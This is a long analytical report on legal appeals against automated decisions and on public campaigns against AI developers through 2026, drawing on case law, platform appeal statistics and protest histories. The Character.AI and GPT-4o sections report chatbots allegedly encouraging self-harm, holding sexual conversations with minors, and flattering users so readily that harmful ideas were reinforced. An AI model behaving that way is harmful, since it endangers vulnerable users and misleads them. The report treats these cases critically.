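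This gives the guild information it might otherwise never have received, but no veto or guaranteed payment. The duty also does not apply to a developer that copies scripts without asking a studio. The guild's main aim in 2026 was to rescue its health fund, and it won at least $321 million in additional contributions to the fund. Writing jobs had also become scarcer, which may have made it harder for the guild to threaten another strike.

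The actors' 2026 contract goes further. Producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital replica, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Members approved the contract with 91.4 per cent of the vote, though turnout was only 19.3 per cent. The union expects the clause to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases. The clause's effect will depend largely on how arbitrators interpret "value", particularly whether producers can count the money saved by not hiring an actor.

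## Legal rights to appeal automated decisions and how often people use them

One person can appeal against a decision about their own loan, account or medical care, whereas a strike needs thousands of people to act together. European law has strengthened this right since 2018, and large online platforms now decide more than 45 million appeals in half a year. Many appeals succeed, but most people never appeal, and a successful appeal usually corrects one decision without changing the system.

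### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. It had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had its first chance to interpret it, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

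The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This partly addresses the problem of responsibility being split between companies. Otherwise, the applicant could have been stuck between a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA, which could say it had decided nothing. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company needs a legal exception even if nobody objects.

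The words "draws strongly" leave room for dispute. A lender that rejects everyone with a score below 500 clearly meets the test, but it is less clear whether a lender does if its staff also consider income and sometimes approve people who score 450. A court would have to examine what the staff do in practice, as the Amsterdam judges did when they dismissed Uber's human review as largely symbolic.

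The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) have since accepted that even a platform's choice of which content to show someone might count as a decision, particularly if it could have serious consequences for them.

### What explanation a company owes

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

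To meet that standard, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a technical account of every step is not enough. The court suggested that the company could show how different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, a company might tell an applicant that she scored 480 and needed 520, and that she would have scored 550 without two late payments in March. If she paid on time that month, she would know to dispute the record of late payments.

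The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The SyRI judges had criticised the lack of such an outside check on a secret model. The applicant must still rely on someone else's judgement about information she cannot see.

### The AI Act's complaint and explanation rights

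The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added two rights. One, in Article 85, lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't require it to reverse a decision or compensate anyone.

Article 86 is closer to what a rejected applicant needs. It applies when an operator uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in *Record Sufficiency* (2026). Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so an operator cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. But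 it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

Amendments that changed the Act's timetable took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before most of the Act was due to apply. They did not move the general start date of 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, so Article 85 is already in force.

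The date for Article 86 is less certain. The article took effect in August with the general provisions, but it applies only if a system counts as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) includes systems that assess creditworthiness in the same group. An operator could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before that date.

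### Appeals to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a more practical route. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons, state whether it used automation and explain how to appeal. The user can first complain to the platform for free, and the platform must not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), an MEP asked the European Commission how it enforces this rule.

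In the Act's first two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms began using a common reporting format for the second half of 2025, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in those reports. Platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of these cases, or 39.1 per cent. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes.

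| Service, July to December 2025 | Share reversed | Complaints (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHEIN | 93.5% | 0.51 |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% | 2.26 |
| Amazon | 67.1% | 0.43 |
| TikTok | 46.2% | 15.41 |
| Snapchat | 11.8% | 0.13 |
| YouTube | 9.6% | 7.01 |

The reversal rates are a poor way to rank the companies. YouTube's low figure could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, receives more hopeless complaints or is reluctant to admit errors. An online shop might restore a listing because the seller corrected it, even if the original removal was justified.

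Appealing has also been harder than the law intended. The Commission raised concerns about Facebook's and Instagram's systems in October 2025. On 30 November 2026, it accepted legally binding commitments from their owner, Meta, and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

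### Outside dispute bodies

A user who loses an appeal to the platform can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but few do. People submitted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The independent bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5 per cent of them.

That percentage overstates how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest bodies, can decide for the user by default if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it did so in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases where it saw the content.

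Users who dispute an account suspension can win by default and still not get their account back. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150, and it disagreed with the platform in 35 per cent of those. The other users either had no decision yet or had won by default, without anyone examining their case. The platform did not have to restore their accounts because these rulings are not binding.

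Compliance depends heavily on the company. According to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, users eventually got what they wanted in 69 per cent of TikTok cases, 53 per cent of LinkedIn cases and under 7 per cent of Meta cases handled by User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights has reason to publicise poor cooperation because it depends on platforms to cooperate, but an outside study that the Commission published in November 2026, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, also concluded that the system's effectiveness depends partly on platforms' cooperation. On 4 December, the Commission opened a wider evaluation of the Act, which will cover internal complaints and outside dispute bodies (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

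### Appeals against American health insurers

American patients also appeal rarely and often win. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials, at least in part. Insurers therefore reversed about 306,000 denials, fewer than one in ten of the total.

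Appeals were rarer still in plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that customers appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. Neither set of figures separates decisions made by software from those made by staff.

### The errors that nobody appeals

TikTok's figures suggest that an appeals process can miss many mistakes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 169.25 million moderation decisions that TikTok reported to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025. If each of TikTok's 15.41 million complaints concerned a different one of those decisions, users appealed against about 9 per cent of them. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of the complaints, or 7.12 million.

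That leaves 153.84 million decisions that nobody appealed. We don't know how many of them were wrong, so the table uses several possible error rates. Its figures are based on the assumption that TikTok decided every complaint correctly.

| Assumed error rate without an appeal | Errors left in place | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.5 million | 82% |
| 5% | 7.7 million | 48% |
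| 10% | 15.4 million | 32% |
| 46.2% (same as appealed cases) | 71.1 million | 9% |

If more than about 4.6 per cent of unappealed decisions are wrong, most errors remain uncorrected. Even a high reversal rate among complaints cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

The data are rough. Trujillo and colleagues found that the number of actions TikTok entered in the database differed considerably from the number in its own report. Some complaints also come from people who wanted TikTok to remove someone else's post, and the database may not contain a matching decision for those complaints.

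The last row is probably too pessimistic, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But some wrong decisions also go unappealed. Someone who loses the account she earns her living from will fight harder than someone who has one joke removed, even if both decisions were equally wrong. People also need to notice the decision, understand the reasons for it and believe that complaining is worth the trouble.

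Reversals can also undercount mistakes among appealed cases. As *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out, when an outside body overturns a decision that the platform had upheld, the platform has missed the error twice. Independent reviewers would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones.

### Whether appeals make a system seem fairer

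The experimental evidence is mixed on whether offering an appeal makes people trust a system more. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal after unfavourable automated moderation decisions. None of the forms of appeal made participants see the decision as fairer, the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or themselves as more in control. In their written appeals, participants often objected to the use of automation or the platform's inconsistency as well as to the decision itself.

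Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more positive result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They gave 267 people scenarios about an automated loan decision and varied the explanation, the human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped.

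The two experiments differ in setting and design, so they don't directly contradict each other. A loan applicant can imagine correcting a specific error, such as a wrong income figure, whereas a social media user may reject the rule itself. An appeal limited to whether the platform applied its rule correctly offers that user little. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions.

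Perceived fairness is also a risky goal, because an operator could improve it with an appeals form that changes nothing. An earlier laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec measured accuracy instead. In a game that imitated content moderation, an outside dispute process led the players acting as platforms to make more accurate decisions. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that this result depended on how the process was designed. Complainants paid a significant fee and got it back only if they won, in which case the platform paid the dispute body. The outcome was also binding. The EU's outside dispute bodies now charge users nothing and cannot bind platforms, so the experiment offers limited support for the current system.

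### Appeals written with AI

Writing an appeal takes time and some skill, and AI tools can now help with both. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18 per cent of the text in American consumers' financial complaints by late 2024.

AI may have helped people win complaints against financial companies. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, by Shin, Kim and Shin, analysed more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Complaints that appeared to use AI were more likely to obtain relief from the company. People who use AI may differ in other ways, such as education, so the paper also reports controlled experiments, which supported the view that AI made complaints clearer and more persuasive. Many of the complaints to the Bureau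 had nothing to do with automated decisions.

The evidence for tools that write health insurance appeals is weaker. Claimable, an American company that sells such appeals, has put its success rate at around 80 per cent. Medicare Advantage insurers already reversed about that share of the denials that people appealed, so the figure alone does not show that the tool improves an appeal's chances. A fair test would randomly offer the tool to some patients and compare how many in each group appealed and eventually received care. The greatest benefit may come from prompting appeals by people who would not otherwise have made them, which a success rate cannot measure.

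Making appeals easier to file could also overwhelm the people who must answer them. If TikTok had 285 staff reviewing complaints, each working 900 hours in the half-year, they would have had about one minute for each of its 15.4 million complaints. If AI tools tripled the number of complaints and TikTok hired no more reviewers, they would have about 20 seconds for each, and their review could easily become a formality.

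Platforms can already suspend people who repeatedly file obviously unfounded complaints. YouTube reported 1,516,915 such suspensions in the second half of 2025. These suspensions save reviewers time, but a crude filter could also block someone who used AI to write several clumsy but justified appeals.

A refundable fee might discourage hopeless appeals, but it would also discourage people with little money or a small grievance. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an industry group for platforms, argue that free access to the EU's outside dispute bodies has encouraged quantity over quality. Platforms pay for these disputes whether they win or lose, so they benefit when there are fewer. Charging platforms more when they lose would instead give them a reason to avoid the errors that lead to appeals.

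## Challenges to the companies that build general-purpose AI, 2018 to 2026

Employees, charities, parents, authors and neighbours have challenged the companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT and Claude that can do many different tasks. They have tried to change what these companies build, how they build it and who controls them. These aims often go further than a successful appeal against TikTok, which restores a post but does not change the company's model. The challengers have won payments, contract cancellations and product restrictions, but only the dispute over OpenAI's structure produced binding terms on the release of models.

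### Google's staff and military contracts

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. They wanted the company to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The staff had leverage because AI specialists were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere.

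The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. For several years, the employees had changed what Google sold, without affecting how it trained its models.

Google employees failed to stop the company's work on Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues attribute this largely to the contract, which prevents Google from withdrawing its services. The Nimbus protesters were asking Google to break an agreement, while the Maven protesters had only needed it to let one lapse. Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024. Large layoffs that began in 2023 may also have weakened its employees' bargaining power.

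### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

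No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as agreement with the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched a new AI company in July.

The letter made the most direct demand about training of any challenge described here, but its only means of pressure was publicity. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals, so each had a reason to continue even if it shared some of the concerns. Pi and colleagues add that the harms were still in the future and that the demand threatened the commercial direction of a whole industry. The letter may have made politicians take the risks more seriously, but that is hard to measure.

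### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to give control of the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit would have kept some shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

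Members of the public usually cannot sue a charity for abandoning its mission, but a state attorney general can. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also oversees charities and their assets in his state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Either could have gone to court over OpenAI's restructuring, and the company had little time for a long dispute because half of a planned $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on it.

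Campaigners therefore concentrated on the two attorneys general. Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers signed an open letter called Not For Private Gain in April 2025. The nonprofit coalition EyesOnOpenAI pressed Bonta to protect the charity's assets. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now a competitor, was suing the company separately.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, this followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter, so the campaigners did not start it, but they gave the officials detailed legal arguments and evidence that the public cared. How much this mattered is unknown because the negotiations were private.

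The attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which some of the letter's organisers wrote, counts 20 concessions. It compares the result with both the old structure and the plan OpenAI first proposed:

| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | None | Appoints directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
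| Duty to put the mission before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The most important term lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, and directors of either body may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least every quarter.

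Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. When the deal took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, and the agreement requires only that two of them be off that board within a year. The same people could therefore approve a product for the PBC and then have to decide for the nonprofit whether it was too dangerous to sell.

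Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. While the nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the shares, the other shareholders would need about 90 per cent of the remaining votes to remove a director against its wishes. If new share issues cut its holding to 15 per cent, they would need only about 78 per cent.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed. It receives its extra shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could influence the safety committee when it decides whether to release a model.

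The public also lost OpenAI's promise to cap profits. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* stresses that the regulators let the company abolish its caps. Under that promise, if AGI earned enormous sums, everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit, which now owns about a quarter of the company.

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's purpose. That seems fair. The campaign preserved part of a power the nonprofit already had and gave two public officials specific terms to enforce. But OpenAI has not published a document that defines some of the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot fully check whether the committee is using them.

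### Character.AI and children

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close business ties to it. Other families also sued, claiming that the chatbots had encouraged self-harm or had sexual conversations with children.

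Garcia argued that Character.AI had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn people about it. The company replied that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case. She let Garcia's main claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design. Because manufacturers must take reasonable care over design, the families could challenge the app's lack of effective age checks without first proving that any particular sentence was unlawful.

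In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day. It also introduced new age checks. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories. The company made these changes before any court had decided whether it was responsible for a death.

The lawsuits were only one source of pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and two senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the announcement. Pi and colleagues credit media scrutiny, regulators and the public-interest groups that coordinated similar cases. Together, the cases showed a recurring danger that might have looked like a tragic exception if only one family had sued.

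The change was also manageable because minors made up less than a tenth of Character.AI's users, according to the company, and it could exclude them without rebuilding its models or closing the service to adults.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements spared the families a trial but produced no ruling on when a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death. The restriction covered only one company's product and one age group, so the families changed access to the chatbots more than the way companies trained them.

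### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also press a company to keep something that may be harming some of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of people complained about losing the older model, which had a warm, flattering manner. Some said they had lost a friend, and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, Altman promised to give paying customers the old model back, and OpenAI restored it the following week.

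The reversal was easy because OpenAI still had the model, but it also raised a safety concern. In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users so readily that it could encourage harmful ideas, and it had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. Safety was not the only reason for removing GPT-4o, since OpenAI also wanted a simpler menu, but the protest kept the more flattering model in use.

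In September OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a more cautious model. Users objected too, and many felt the company was treating adults like children. Their complaint deserves some weight, because a person who relies on a chatbot for comfort may suffer if it suddenly changes. But users whom a model has drawn into delusion or despair may not recognise the harm, so they may be less likely to complain than satisfied users who miss the old model.

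OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which could mean several hundred thousand people. By then, several families had sued OpenAI over deaths they linked to GPT-4o. The model's supporters protested again, but this time OpenAI did not restore it.

### Authors against Anthropic

Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2024 for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. He compared it to teaching children to write by having them read. He also found it lawful to buy printed books and scan them. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate websites to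 build a permanent library.

The second finding gave the authors great leverage, because American copyright law sets damages for each work without requiring proof of lost sales. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum is $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For the 482,460 works eventually covered, Anthropic could have owed between $362 million and $72 billion. Alsup allowed the authors to sue as a class in July 2025, and within weeks the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

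A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). This left about $3,127 for each claimed work. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half, so an author with one book would receive about $1,564. The publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, expected around $21 million.

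Rights holders claimed 91 per cent of the works in the Anthropic settlement, whereas fewer than a third of the people with unlawful Robodebts registered for the second Australian settlement. Publishers had the staff and the financial incentive to file thousands of claims, which probably helped. But the Anthropic settlement excluded authors whose books were not registered for copyright in time, even if Anthropic had downloaded them. About 100 authors and publishers opted out and sued separately. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August, and a dissatisfied author also appealed, which could delay the payments.

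The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files, but not to withdraw Claude or ask permission before training on books it has bought. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, welcomed the case as confirmation that training on books is fair use. A developer can avoid a similar bill by buying a second-hand copy for $15 and scanning it, and the author receives nothing from that sale.

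The authors therefore changed how a developer obtains its training data, but the developer can still train on their work. Whether other companies may do the same remains open. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent, and other judges need not follow Alsup. Hollywood's writers and studios also did not settle whether companies may train on existing scripts.

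### Opposition to data centres

General-purpose models need data centres, buildings full of computers that use large amounts of electricity and often water. Residents near a proposed site have a form of influence that authors and employees lack, because a developer usually needs the local government's permission to build. Residents can attend hearings, sue over planning decisions and vote out the officials who make them.

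Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American data center projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Its parent company, 10a Labs, sells the detailed version of this research, so it has some interest in the problem looking important. Data Center Watch also supplied the figures below for 2025, which Fortune (2026) reported, and for the second quarter, which TechSpot reported in *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from another tracker, Relae, and were reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

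| Period | What the tracker counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The last row leaves out delays, so it does not show that opposition collapsed. Cancellations rose from seven in the same quarter of 2025 to 16. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

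Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, pollution and the loss of land. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 190-acre data center campus after protests and petitions over water use, air quality and who would pay for new power lines and other infrastructure. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developer blamed changes to zoning rules. Secrecy also angers people. In Peculiar, Missouri, non-disclosure agreements stopped elected representatives from telling residents about a project, according to Pi and colleagues.

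These complaints rarely concern what the models can do, partly because a planning board can consider noise and water but has no obvious power to reject a building on the grounds that the AI inside might be dangerous. The narrow focus has also helped the campaigns win support from both parties, and people who use chatbots every day can still oppose a row of diesel generators behind their homes.

The movement has grown well beyond individual towns. By November 2026, Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres that year and favoured tighter controls in 46, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). On 14 July, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. S&P Global reports that lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of those bills had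 failed and a governor had vetoed another.

Local objections sometimes fail. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began a few weeks later.

There is little sign so far that the opposition has slowed the industry as a whole. In North America's main markets, data-centre capacity grew by 33.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, and the amount under construction reached a record, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by those bans at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027.

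Both figures may understate the effect. Bans accounted for only four of the 16 cancellations in the third quarter, so a count of bans misses most of the projects that local opposition stopped. Most of the buildings now going up received approval before the protests spread, so refusals in 2026 would reduce the capacity available in later years. But some of the delayed projects might have struggled anyway. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside community opposition as causes of delay.

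Developers can also move a refused project to another county, because a company can train a model far from the people who will use it. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, argues that data centres are moving to places whose residents cannot refuse them. This is plausible, but testing it would require tracking where each developer went after losing a site. If Kump is right, well-organised towns are protecting themselves partly at the expense of weaker ones, while AI development continues much as before. Statewide halts would be harder to avoid, especially if several large states adopted them together.

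### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for deciding that February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

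Like the 2023 letter, the statement concerns how a company develops its most capable models, and no one is obliged to act on it. But it names one company, which presents itself as unusually careful and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors, customers and prospective employees may therefore take more notice of it than they did of the 2023 letter, which addressed the whole industry. The statement was published less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to know whether they will.

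## What comparisons of many cases show about success and failure

Three research teams have compared dozens of disputes over algorithmic systems to find out why operators withdraw some systems and keep others. The cases show that operators often withdraw a system without a court order, and that a withdrawn system can return in another form. The cases are weaker evidence of what makes a challenge succeed, because the researchers mostly chose ones that had already attracted attention.

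### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. During 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They found 33 in North America, 10 in Britain, 11 in the rest of Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. They studied 12 cases in depth, including SyRI, Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, and interviewed 23 people.

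A system could have several recorded reasons for its cancellation, and the average was more than two. These were the most common:

| Reason for cancellation | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---:|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
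| Critical review by a public body | 12 |

Governments' own doubts were the most common reason for dropping a system, but the count cannot show how often outside critics had raised those doubts first. Some operators did not need outside pressure to reconsider. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside experts to review PRECOBS, a crime-prediction system it was testing, and then decided not to adopt it.

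In nine of the 19 cases in the legal category, city councils had banned facial recognition or predictive policing, which is software that forecasts where crime will happen. Redden and colleagues also classed 18 of the 61 cancellations as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, but could not always tell whether the local police had ever tried the technology.

### How campaigns unfold

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns, including failed ones, and divided them into six phases. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or does harm. In diagnosis they gather evidence, and in dissemination they publicise it. Dialogue covers the operator's reply, and decision covers its choice to repair, keep or withdraw the system. The last phase, death, covers what follows a withdrawal, including any compensation.

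The phases can take a few days. Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered since February 2022. In May 2023 a news report revealed that NEDA had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice, such as to count calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. A NEDA vice-president accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, NEDA announced that it would shut Tessa down.

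Pittsburgh began testing predictive policing in February 2017, but the public found out only 20 months later, in October 2018, when the researchers involved published a paper. Students requested official records and later gathered about 3,600 signatures. In June 2020, amid protests over the murder of George Floyd, the city said the trial had ended, and the city council banned the technology that September.

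Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns can repeat or skip phases. The scheme is therefore loose enough to fit almost any public dispute, and it describes campaigns better than it explains their results.

Their seven factors relate more to how quickly systems were dropped. Consumer products were dropped faster than systems that organisations used on people who did not know about them. Stand-alone products were easier to drop than systems on which other procedures depended. Systems were also dropped sooner when the public learned of them early, outsiders had access to them, criticism was visible, they had a clearly stated purpose that critics could attack, and lawmakers were willing to act.

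Missouri's case shows the value of early notice. The state published a new formula for home-care eligibility before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and found that many people would lose care. The state delayed the change until October 2024, and Pi and colleagues report that fewer people lost coverage than first projected.

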